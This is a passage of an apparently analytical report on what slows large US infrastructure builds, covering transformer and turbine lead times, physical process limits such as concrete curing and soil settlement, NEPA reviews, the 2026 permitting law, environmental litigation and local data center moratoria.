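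Massachusetts had first chosen a different line, Northern Pass, which failed to get its permits in New Hampshire. A dataset of finished projects would omit it, along with the many projects that withdraw from interconnection queues. This can make permitting look faster than it is, because the projects with the worst delays may never finish. Of the lines that developers proposed in 2020, only those that took six years or less can be complete by now, so the average for finished lines will also look short. An analyst can reduce this bias by following every project that started in a given year and recording each unfinished one as taking at least the time elapsed so far. Not all cancellations are permitting failures. California's grid operator, for example, canceled about $3.1 billion of transmission projects in two planning rounds because the state no longer needed them.

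Applicants also cause some of the delay that appears to come from agencies. The Public Advocates Office notes that developers sometimes submit incomplete environmental assessments and then need more time to complete them. SunZia's developer updated its application in September 2021, three months after the bureau's formal notice. Delay that appears to come from a developer can also have other causes. For a separate project in Riverside, the utility did not apply to the state until 2015, nine years after the grid operator approved the line. During that time, a city was carrying out an environmental review, and lawsuits from other cities contributed to the delay.

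The hardest bias to correct comes from developers who slow down because they expect to wait. Construction specialists call this pacing. A contractor who knows that a piece of equipment will be late has no reason to pay overtime to finish the steel frame that will hold it. The records then show two delays, late equipment and late steel, although Hoshino and colleagues point out that there is only one.

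In the invented data center, suppose crews could have finished the site in 12 months but took 18 because the grid connection was so far behind. Waiving the study would then save 18 months, not 12, because the crews would have worked faster. Or suppose the developer timed the transformer to arrive just as the network upgrades ended, to avoid paying for it early. If the delivery date is held fixed, the but-for test shows no saving from waiving the study, although waiving it would have saved 12 months if the transformer had been ordered earlier. The analyst therefore has to ask what the developer would have done without the wait, and the best evidence is often a similar project whose builders had nothing else to wait for.

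## Estimating the physical minimum

The physical minimum is the time a build would take if the builder never had to wait. Estimating it requires knowing how long each step takes once it starts. These durations are hard to find for equipment, because published figures usually give the time from order to delivery, which includes any wait before production starts.

### Making a transformer and waiting for one

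Large power transformers change the voltage of electricity as it enters or leaves the grid. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, in which average delivery times were 128 weeks for these transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up units that connect power plants to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine reported that analysts at the consulting firm PwC put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

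Manufacturers spend only a small part of that time making the transformer. Prolec GE Waukesha's *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024), a presentation by a US manufacturer, gives typical production times of 20 to 80 days. Even if a large unit takes three months to make, that is about a tenth of the 128 weeks.

The rest includes ordinary preparation as well as order backlog. Engineers have to design the unit, the customer has to approve the drawings, and the factory has to buy steel and copper. Older lead times help to separate this preparation from the backlog. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Building a transformer can hardly have changed much in three years, so most of the extra 70 weeks must have been spent waiting for a production slot or for materials. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told Power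 Magazine that he could deliver a standard unit 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. As a seller, he has an incentive to quote short lead times, but his figure is close to the 2021 average.

The normal lead time is uncertain, though. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that over four years, lead times rose from about six months to more than two years. If six months was normal, backlog accounts for even more of today's wait.

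Whether the three months of fabrication belong in the physical minimum depends on how many facilities a scenario includes. A single developer might find a suitable transformer in a warehouse and need only a few weeks to move, install and test it. If thousands of factories were built at once, manufacturers would have to make new transformers for them, although most of that work could happen during construction.

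Switchgear, the equipment that controls circuits and disconnects them when something fails, had an average lead time of 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Gas turbines take much longer to get. The estimate of nearly six years to clear GE Vernova's order book assumes constant output, but GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026) sets out plans to raise output from 20 gigawatts a year to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those targets, the company could clear the same orders in about four and a half years. Buyers can't easily switch manufacturers, because backlogs have also grown to 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts of large turbines at Mitsubishi (Jaffe, 2026), though none of these figures shows how long a turbine takes to make.

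A buyer can keep the backlog from delaying a project by ordering early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

### What limits the manufacturers

Transformer makers have good reason to expand, since Wood Mackenzie has observed a fourfold increase in their margins on power transformers. But those margins depend on scarcity, so a manufacturer that expands too much could lose them.

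Custom design also makes expansion harder. Manufacturers often build only one or two transformers from each design, and skilled workers do much of the assembly by hand, according to Doble Engineering's *Core-Form Transformer Manufacturing Process*. Capable robots could help with assembly. Utilities could also agree on more standard designs, which would let one transformer replace another.

New plants take years to open. Hitachi Energy plans a factory in Mississippi (Walton 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). Construction starts in late 2026 and production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). Existing plants can increase output sooner. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one type of switchgear in 2025 and plans to ship about 10,500 in 2026, partly by adding shifts and robots to factories it already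 has.

Metal shortages can limit the production of grid equipment even if manufacturers build more factories. Only one US mill makes the specialized steel that large transformers need for their cores. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) estimates how much material the United States would need for transformers, converters and similar equipment. In its high-growth case, supply falls about 28.5% short of demand by 2030. Copper limits production from 2027, and steel and nickel become additional constraints later. Data center transformers need about 280 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere of capacity, more than four times as much as conventional ones.

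An analyst can't infer from this shortage how long a transformer takes to make, and the shortage may not happen. Tuddenham reports that transformer supply would be adequate if demand grew only modestly. Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a proxy for manufacturing limits because detailed factory data is often secret, so their results can't show whether factory capacity or metal would run out first. Manufacturers can also wind some transformers with aluminum, which makes them bulkier.

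Tarver blames utilities for the wait, saying their vendor lists and qualification rules keep out suppliers who could deliver sooner. Power Magazine found this hard to verify and pointed out that utilities have legitimate reasons to be careful, including testing and cybersecurity. If he is even partly right, utilities could shorten the wait by changing their own procedures.

### Processes that resist hurry

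Concrete hardens as cement reacts with water, and adding workers doesn't speed up the reaction. Heat does, but a thick foundation already warms itself as it hardens, and it may crack if the inside gets much hotter than the surface. Engineers usually specify concrete by its strength after 28 days, but crews don't normally have to wait that long before building on it. The physical minimum should therefore include only the time until the concrete can carry its next load, which may be a few days.

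Water also limits how fast operators can heat a new furnace lining. If they heat it too quickly, the water inside turns to steam faster than it can escape, and the lining can burst. They therefore raise the temperature in stages, which can take days.

Chemical plants have a similar problem with some catalysts, the materials that speed up their reactions. The iron catalyst for making ammonia often arrives as an oxide, which operators convert to active metal with hydrogen. The conversion produces water vapor, which can damage the fresh catalyst, so they have to do it slowly. A plant can save time by buying catalyst that its supplier has already partly converted.

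Transformer makers must dry the paper and board that insulate the coils. Your Electrical Guide says the conventional hot-air method can take more than seven days for a 220-kilovolt unit, and larger units take longer. Virginia Transformer's *Transforming Energy for America* describes a faster method using hot vapor. For units too big for its ovens, the company sprays on hot oil until the insulation reaches the required dryness.

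The longest of these waits can be for soft ground to settle. A heavy building squeezes water out of the clay beneath it, and the ground sinks as the water leaves. In the standard theory, the time this takes is

*t* = *T* · *H*² / *c*

where *H* is the farthest the water has to travel to escape, *c* measures how readily the clay consolidates, and *T* is about 0.85 for 90% of the settlement. Suppose a layer of clay is 10 meters thick and drains at the top and bottom, so *H* is 5 meters. If *c* is 2 square meters a year, the wait is more than ten years. Builders can shorten it to roughly ten months by pushing vertical drains into the clay about a meter and a half apart, so that the water has less far to go. They can also drive piles down to firm ground and avoid most of the wait.

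Commissioning tests are hard to speed up for a different reason. A 30-day run at full load is meant to find faults that don't show up in the first week, so a shorter run could miss them. In an advanced chip factory, a wafer takes about three months to pass through all the steps, so engineers may have to wait that long to see the full effect of a change to an early step. An owner could skip some of these tests, but skipping them wouldn't remove any faults.

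### Three ways to set the bound

One method is to add up the process times along the critical path. This makes every assumption visible, but the total is usually too short because it leaves out time lost to mistakes, bad weather and crews getting in each other's way.

Another way to estimate the minimum is to use the fastest completed project. Most factories take one to two years to build, while a widely quoted record for Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is 168 days. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives eight months for the same factory, from groundbreaking to trial production. That is about 45% longer, seemingly because the two figures use different start and end dates.

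A record build time can be misleadingly short because it leaves out much of the preparation. Before the official start, a developer may have finished the design, stockpiled spare parts and chosen a flat site with firm ground. If Chevron's power plant turns out to be quick to build, its record could omit the two years between ordering the turbines and signing the agreement with Microsoft. The fastest of many projects has probably also had some luck. But a record can also be longer than the physical minimum, because it may include days when crews were waiting for an inspector.

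The third method starts with an ordinary project and asks how much time round-the-clock crews could save. If *F* is the time that processes such as hardening take, *L* the time that depends on labor and *k* the increase in working hours, the new total is

*T* = *F* + *L* / *k*

A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times as many as a 40-hour working week. If work ran around the clock, a 12-month project with three months of fixed processes would take about five months, because only the other nine months would shrink. For a typical factory, three to six months seems plausible with robots working day and night and AI planning the deliveries, but nobody has yet shown this.

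Dividing a construction time by 4.2 to estimate the physical minimum works only if the original crews worked ordinary hours. At Abilene, the first two buildings took 12 months with people already working around the clock, so dividing that time by 4.2 would count the night shift twice.

All three methods are worth trying because a disagreement between them can expose an error. For example, if the process times add up to more than the record, either at least one process can go faster than the analyst thought or the record leaves out some of the work.

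### How new factories delay robot output

Denain and Rivière show how much construction time matters when demand suddenly rises. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and imagine that at the end of 2027 robots become useful enough to create enormous demand. They think a new factory built with unlimited money would take six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 months is usual, and two years or more in most Western countries.

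Much of 2028 would therefore go to building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by then, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Applying only the growth rates from past surges, such as wartime production, had given them 10 to 30 million.

Besides construction, the lower estimate also reflects the supply of reducers, the gears that let a robot's small motors move heavy limbs. If each humanoid uses six planetary reducers, the world's current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase reducer output 10 to 30 times under such demand.

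Building many factories at once raises the number of robots they can eventually make, but it doesn't make the first factory open sooner. Making ten million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If each wave of factories depends on machines made by the previous one, three years allows four waves if each takes eight months, but only one if each takes two years.

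Builders in China and the West have access to similar technology, so China's shorter times show that most of the two years taken in the West is not physically necessary. The difference might come from permits, experienced crews or nearby suppliers. Western companies can save time by converting existing car plants. Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant to make electric vehicles still took eight to ten months, which suggests that installing and adjusting a production line can take as long as constructing the building.

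These estimates assume human managers and exclude robots that help build more robots. The much faster robot production in *AI 2027* depends on both superintelligent management and robot labor.

The relevant delay for a growth model is also somewhat shorter than the construction time. If builders use materials evenly over a six-month project, the first steel beam sits idle for six months and the last machine for almost no time, so the average delay is about three months.

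### A bound for one factory

This example assumes a robot factory on firm ground, with its design finished, approvals granted and building materials on site. All durations below are invented except the transformer's. In theory, working around the clock gives crews 4.2 times as many hours, but the example assumes that maintenance and crowding reduce the gain to a factor of three.

| Step | Fixed weeks | Labor weeks, 40-hour week | Total weeks, round-the-clock crews |
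|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Frame and roof | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Production line | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| Testing and trial production | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 48 | 22 |

With ordinary working hours, the factory takes 54 weeks. Round-the-clock crews reduce this to 22 weeks, or about five months.

The factory also needs a transformer before testing can start. If the manufacturer begins making it on the first day of construction and takes 12 weeks, and delivery and installation take another three, the transformer is ready in week 15, just as the production line is finished. Crews who achieved the full factor of 4.2 would finish the line in week 11 and then wait for power, so they would save less than a week overall. With a transformer already in a warehouse, they could finish the project in about 17 weeks.

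The 22-week factory project would take 138 weeks if the transformer took 128 weeks to arrive. Building on soft clay would lengthen the original 22 weeks to about 65, because the ground would need ten months to settle even with drains installed.

The 22-week estimate is well below the eight months, or 35 weeks, that Tesla needed to reach trial production in Shanghai. A careful estimate for this factory is therefore 22 to 35 weeks, and the lower figure depends on crews that don't exist yet. A scenario in which the factory opens after ten weeks would need better engineering, such as prefabricated sections or a faster way to find faults, because its approvals already take no time.

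## Environmental review and permits

The robot factory in that example had every approval before work began, but a developer in the United States has to obtain them. Critics most often blame delays on the environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law. Many private projects need only a state air permit and a county zoning decision, so they never go through this review.

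### How a federal review works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies, not developers, to prepare a "detailed statement" for any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment (Federal Register, 2026). A private project comes under the act only if it needs federal land, funding or permits.

NEPA doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful option. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* notes that completing a review doesn't grant or deny approval, although an agency may need the review before it can issue a permit under another law. The developer would still need that permit if Congress abolished NEPA.

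The agency first decides whether its part in the project counts as a major federal action. If so, it checks for a categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as routine maintenance. If no exclusion fits and the agency isn't sure how serious the effects will be, it writes an environmental assessment. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or to a full environmental impact statement. An agency that expects significant effects can go straight to the impact statement. In emergencies, agencies follow special procedures instead.

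| Level of review | When an agency uses it | Deadline | Page limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | This type of action normally has no significant effect | None | None |
| Environmental assessment | The agency is unsure whether the effects are significant | 1 year | 75 |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency expects significant effects | 2 years | 150, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects |

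Congress added these deadlines and page limits in 2023. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, an agency preparing a full statement publishes a notice of intent, studies the project and its alternatives, and releases a draft for comment. It then revises the draft into a final statement and announces its choice in a record of decision.

Full environmental impact statements make up roughly 1% of NEPA reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). Those reviews include very minor actions, so a 500-mile power line across public land has a far higher than 1% chance of needing a full statement. A factory on private land that needs nothing from a federal agency isn't counted.

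### How long full statements take

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, has published most of the official figures.

| Final statements issued | What the figure measures | Median, years | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2017 | Notice of intent to record of decision | 3.6 | A quarter took less than 2.2 years |
| 2021–2024 | Notice of intent to final statement | 2.4 | 39% took no more than two years |
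| 2024 | Notice of intent to final statement | 2.2 | About 41% took no more than two years |

For the earliest period, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ, 2018) found that 1,161 environmental impact statements took a mean of 4.5 years, well above the median because some reviews were extremely slow. JD Supra, citing CEQ's 2020 update, reports that a quarter took more than six years and that the Federal Highway Administration averaged more than seven. These figures omit statements that had not yet led to a decision, which probably included some of the slowest.

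ACEC's *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a handout from an engineering trade group, still gives the old average of more than 4.5 years as current. Comparing that with the 2024 figure of 2.2 years would exaggerate the improvement, because the first is a mean that runs to the record of decision and the second is a median that stops at the final statement. On a consistent measure, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) puts the 2024 median 28% below that of 2020 and 20% below that of 2010. These percentages imply medians of about 3.1 years in 2020 and 2.8 in 2010, so reviews took longer in 2020 than in 2010 and then sped up.

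The White House's AI assessment gave about four years for a full environmental impact statement. That is therefore longer than a typical one takes today, though many individual projects still take that long.

### Where the time goes

Official data cannot show how much of a review's time was spent on work and how much on waiting. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) divides each review into stages at the notice of intent, the draft, the final statement and the decision. In the year before a draft appears, biologists might be counting birds, the applicant might be redrawing a route, or no one might be working on the review.

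Some of the time a review takes would be hard to remove. Until 2025, government-wide rules gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft, only about 6% of the 2.2-year median. Fieldwork can take much longer. If a site needs wildlife surveys in all four seasons, and they start after the notice of intent, they take 12 of the median review's 26 months. The comment period takes another month and a half, which leaves about 13 months for analysis, writing, negotiation between agencies and idle time. Even if AI wrote the draft overnight and the file never sat idle, this review would still take more than a year.

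Much of the applicant's work happens before the official review period begins. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the two-year deadline ran from the earliest of several events, including the agency's decision that an environmental impact statement was necessary and its notice to the applicant that the application was complete. CEQ has since withdrawn that regulation, but the 2023 law has similar starting points. SunZia's second review took 38 months from the developer's first request to the decision, and 15 of those months passed before the formal notice. An agency can also make its reviews appear faster by taking longer to accept applications as complete, which doesn't help the developer.

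### Permits that a private project may need anyway

A gas-fired power plant needs an air permit, and Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA. The permitting agency has a year to decide on a complete application for a major source of pollution. Before that, the applicant may have to collect up to a year of air measurements if existing data aren't good enough. Texas issued minor permits for the Abilene project, which avoided most of this process. A NEPA waiver would not have sped up the project's air permitting.

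Water permits depend on the site. A developer who wants to fill a federally protected wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which has quick general permits for small fills and a slower individual process for larger ones. In 2023, the Supreme Court reduced the number of wetlands that federal law protects. Willson (2026) reports in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that the ruling has let new data centers speed through federal permitting and that this is affecting nearby communities. The permit requirement reflects a physical limit, because a wetland can't soak up floodwater once a developer has filled it.

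Endangered species can require federal involvement in an otherwise private project. If a project that needs a federal permit could harm a listed species, the permitting agency has to consult the government's wildlife experts, and a formal consultation normally takes up to 135 days. If no federal agency is otherwise involved, a developer whose project would kill or injure listed animals needs a federal permit, and issuing it can require a NEPA review.

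States also have siting rules and environmental review laws, which a federal waiver would not normally suspend. *Lawsuit* (Farah, 2026) reports that an environmental group has asked a Wisconsin court to cancel a permit for a $15 billion data center, arguing that the project lacks a required environmental review.

Building on federal land makes NEPA much harder to avoid. In October 2026, a federal appeals board agreed that the Bureau of Land Management had to conduct a separate environmental review before the first commercial data center on US public land could proceed. The decision rejected the project's approval, according to News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back* (2026).

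### Ordinary reforms and their results so far

The deadlines that Congress set in June 2023 explain little of the improvement in 2024. A statement that took the median 2.2 years and came out in 2024 must have started in 2021 or 2022, before the deadlines existed. The official release reports that 39% of statements from 2021 to 2024 were finished within two years. C3 News Magazine gives the 39% figure for statements since the 2023 law, up from 29% before, but the period in the official release began more than two years before the law. CEQ expected the reforms to have more effect on statements that agencies finished later.

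The new standard limit of 150 pages is far below the length of past environmental impact statements. The R Street Institute (2021) put the median at 490 pages in 2016 and 312 in 2019. But appendices don't count toward the limit, so an agency can shorten the main text by moving material into them.

In February 2025, CEQ withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations, and confirmed the decision in January 2026. Agencies now mainly follow their own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, and many rewrote theirs in mid-2025. A developer who needs approvals from three agencies may therefore face three sets of rules. An environmental impact statement that began in July 2025 and took the median time would not be finished until autumn 2027, so the first results under the new procedures will cover only the fastest reviews.

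Congress has also let developers pay for faster environmental reviews. In June 2025, a Senate committee proposed that developers could pay 125% of the cost of preparing a review to get an environmental assessment in 180 days or a full environmental impact statement in a year, according to ENR's *Senate Committee Advances Budget With Fast-Tracked NEPA Option*. A version became law the next month. Agencies could finish more reviews each year if they use the money to hire people, but if they move existing staff to the paid reviews instead, everyone else will wait longer.

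President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permitting applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with related infrastructure. It directs agencies to find exclusions that could cover these projects, and to presume that a project isn't a major federal action if federal money pays for less than half of it. The order does little for a data center that had no federal involvement.

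The order also directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up air and water permitting, which could affect more projects. Waters (2026), in *Data Center Permits Draw Public Pushback*, reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed letting states drop federal notice and hearing requirements for minor air permits. Nearly 200 groups and 14 states objected. Dropping the 30-day comment period would save little time on a two-year construction project, but the comment period may be the only way some neighbors find out about a plant before the state approves it. The same month, EPA guidance exempted power plants not connected to the public grid from its acid rain program, according to Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*.

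### The 2026 permitting law

A much larger change came at the end of 2026. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on November 19. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor and 11 Republicans against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) dates the president's signature to December 3.

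*Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) describes a bill that limits the scope and length of NEPA and Clean Water Act reviews and the duration of lawsuits. The bill also makes it harder for the government to revoke a permit, which renewable energy groups wanted after the Trump administration had obstructed their projects. Oil and gas companies and the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labor unions, also supported the bill.

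The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarizes the bill as introduced. The bill would let agencies combine exclusions to cover one project and rely on an equivalent state or tribal review instead of preparing their own. Agencies would have 180 days, until about June 2027, to revise their procedures. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) lists some gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and infrastructure repairs under $10 million among the actions that could avoid detailed review.

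Lawyer David Bookbinder argues in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill "effectively repeals" NEPA, partly because it sets no standard for the state reviews that can replace federal ones, though he acknowledges that it makes renewable energy easier to permit and improves transmission policy. He was writing before the Senate amended the bill. *ENR and EPW Democrats' Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* shows that the amendment narrowed some exclusions, for example by keeping transportation projects under NEPA unless the federal share is below $10 million. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to senators, environmental law scholars replied that the amendment left the bill "essentially intact". They warned that the bill would make it easier to destroy wetlands that protect poor communities on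 the Gulf Coast from storm surges.

A forecaster can reasonably assume fewer and shorter federal reviews from 2027, but nobody can yet measure how much time the law saves.

### Deadlines in the European Union

European Union deadlines usually cover the whole permitting process, while the two-year US limit applies only to the environmental statement. Under a 2023 directive, national authorities have two years to decide on most onshore renewable energy projects. The limit falls to one year in "acceleration areas", where the government has already assessed the likely effects of building. Offshore projects get an extra year in both cases.

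The Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 sets permitting limits of 12 to 18 months for factories that make products such as batteries and solar panels, and shorter limits for projects that a government designates as strategic. These limits exclude the time a developer spends preparing the environmental report, so a factory with an 18-month limit could still need another year for surveys.

Acceleration areas could save more time than a shorter deadline, because the government does much of the fieldwork before any developer applies. If thousands of factories needed sites, a government could survey whole regions in advance and still keep the protection that the surveys provide.

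### The dispute over slow reviews

Supporters of the 2026 law see review as a large part of the problem. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) calls NEPA reviews burdensome and vulnerable to litigation. In a summary of an earlier reform bill, the House Natural Resources Committee (2021) argued that longer reviews had not brought greater environmental protection. The Center for Growth and Opportunity offers some support for this view. It finds that solar and wind projects have the longest environmental impact statements, while nuclear and hydroelectric projects tend to have the shortest, the opposite of what one might expect if length tracked danger. However, length may also depend on the site, since a new solar farm can cover miles of undisturbed desert and a nuclear review may concern a 40-year-old plant.

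The Center for Progressive Reform argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay and that up to 98% of federal decisions avoid a full environmental impact statement. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data to show that NEPA played a significant role in delays. But a lack of data doesn't show that the role was small. The 98% figure is also a poor guide to power lines and mines, which are much more likely than the average federal decision to need a full statement.

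Defenders of review also blame delays on short staffing, low funding and weak applications. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. California's Public Advocates Office found that some developers submitted incomplete environmental assessments, and the sponsors of the 2026 law evidently thought agencies needed help with staffing, since they included a subtitle on hiring and retention. The new fee could provide a better test. If paid reviews take half as long with the same surveys and quality of analysis, and unpaid reviews don't slow down, then a shortage of staff must explain much of the ordinary wait.

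It is even harder to establish whether the extra time improves the result. The R Street Institute found that agencies that spent longer preparing reviews tended to win more often in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. Careful preparation may explain these differences, but the Forest Service also approves logging, which attracts opponents however good the paperwork is. A court victory also shows only that the agency followed the law, not that it protected a forest.

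A better measure would compare the project each developer proposed with the version the agency approved, to see, for instance, whether a road was moved away from a nesting site. Researchers now have more material for such work. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) draws on the largest public collection of NEPA documents, which a national laboratory assembled. But documents rarely show how long a file sat unread. Agencies could fill that gap by recording each day whether a review was waiting for the applicant, another agency, a survey season or their own staff.

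## Lawsuits, local refusals and labor rules

Even after an agency approves a project, construction may not be able to start because opponents sue, the county refuses to allow the building, or the developer can't find enough workers legally allowed to do the job. AI and robots could relieve a shortage of electricians, but they can't lift an injunction or reverse a zoning vote.

### What a lawsuit stops

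People who object to a federally approved project usually sue the agency that approved it. They have to show that the project would cause them concrete harm, which an environmental group can do through a member who lives nearby or uses the land. They generally have six years to sue, but projects typically faced their first challenge less than six months after final approval, according to *The Procedural Hangover*, an analysis of more than 1,400 NEPA cases by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permitting. Nonprofit groups took part in 75% of the judgments.

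Filing a lawsuit doesn't by itself stop construction. A judge can issue an injunction to stop work, but usually only if the challengers are likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. If they win, the judge can cancel the approval, which lawyers call vacatur, or send the review back for correction and leave the approval in force. A lender may also hold back money until the case ends, which delays the project without a court order.

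A lawsuit can last much longer than the court order that stops work. In September 2013, an environmental group sued over the Smokey Project, a plan to reduce wildfire risk on about 7,000 acres of California forest. The last appeal ended nearly six years later, but the injunction lasted only 13 months, from February 2017 to March 2018. In 2020, a huge fire burned the whole area before the work had begun in earnest. The Breakthrough Institute blames the lawsuit for years of delay, though it accepts that nobody can tell how much the unfinished work contributed to the fire. More than a year passed between the final ruling and the fire, so the Forest Service may also have been short of money or crews.

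### How often challengers sue and win

Large projects end up in court far more often than the roughly 1 in 450 NEPA decisions that the law's defenders often cite. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favors permitting reform, objects to that figure because few of those decisions needed a full environmental impact statement. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* covers 355 projects that completed a federal study between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of those that needed a full statement in court, and nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, published by the research group Resources for the Future, finds that opponents sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects. The samples differ, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on either solar figure alone.

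Most challengers lose. In the Breakthrough Institute's data, 26% of rulings found a legal flaw and required the agency to redo at least some of its analysis. If 28% of large projects face a lawsuit and 26% of those lose, about 7% of all large projects lose in court. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets and one project can have several rulings. Win rates also depend on which cases people choose to bring, and Legal Planet has criticized a report on NEPA litigation for inferring too much from win rates.

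Even a case that the agency wins can take a long time. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. For energy projects, the median time from final approval to final ruling was three years. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* finds that appealed cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its review. The average risk is modest, and it matters most for a scenario with thousands of factories, but a scenario that depends on one particular power line has to allow for a six-year case.

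Fear of lawsuits also causes delays that don't appear in court records. According to the Institute for Progress, a court can overturn an entire approval if challengers prove the review was arbitrary in any respect. Agencies therefore have a reason to study every effect an opponent might raise. The extra months appear in the project's schedule as environmental review, so an analyst who removes only the time spent on the lawsuit will leave them in.

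### The Seven County decision

In May 2025, the Supreme Court tried to reduce that fear. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. A lower court had canceled the approval because the federal rail board hadn't fully studied the effects of more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that courts now owe agencies "substantial agency deference" on these reviews. Agencies also don't have to analyze projects that are separate in time or place from the one they are approving, or that they don't control.

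The effect on who wins is hard to see so far. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) examined 44 later decisions and found that agencies had won more than 80%. Agencies had won about 80% of the earlier appeals that the Breakthrough Institute studied, although challengers may now be bringing different cases.

The change in what courts do after an agency loses may matter more for construction. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) reported in March that lower courts had canceled only three agency actions since the ruling. WilmerHale finds that judges increasingly leave an approval in force while the agency corrects its review, and that developers can argue for this more strongly once they have started building. The firm expects opponents to rely more on other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act.

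Nobody can yet tell whether agencies have become less cautious, because a typical full statement begun after the ruling is still unfinished. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* that developers have not rushed to take advantage of the ruling, and attributes this to cautious business sentiment. The ruling does not affect lawsuits under state law, such as the one against the Wisconsin data center.

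### Local refusals

Cities and counties control most land use through zoning. If the zoning allows data centers "by right", a developer who meets the written standards can build without a vote. Otherwise, each project needs approval from local officials, who can refuse it. They can also adopt a moratorium, which pauses a whole category of development, usually while they write new rules. According to Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), courts generally defer to such decisions and most commonly uphold pauses of six months to a year.

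Virginia and Pennsylvania bar local moratoria on data centers, but that doesn't guarantee developers approval. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, concluded that it couldn't impose a moratorium, so it ended the automatic right to build data centers. Each one now needs special approval by vote.

Counts of moratoria vary a lot. In April 2026, Bommarito found at least 222 communities with a moratorium, a count that includes pauses on solar, wind and battery projects. The same month, Interconnected, an investor's newsletter, was tracking 55 active data center moratoria, and by August its count had reached 183. In September, Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026) counted 632 jurisdictions that had paused data center construction. Adhikari's employer sells data on local government meetings, so it benefits if developers worry about those meetings. The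 October count in ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes permanent bans.

Voters have since added more restrictions. On November 3, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. They chose some form of restriction in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centers. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

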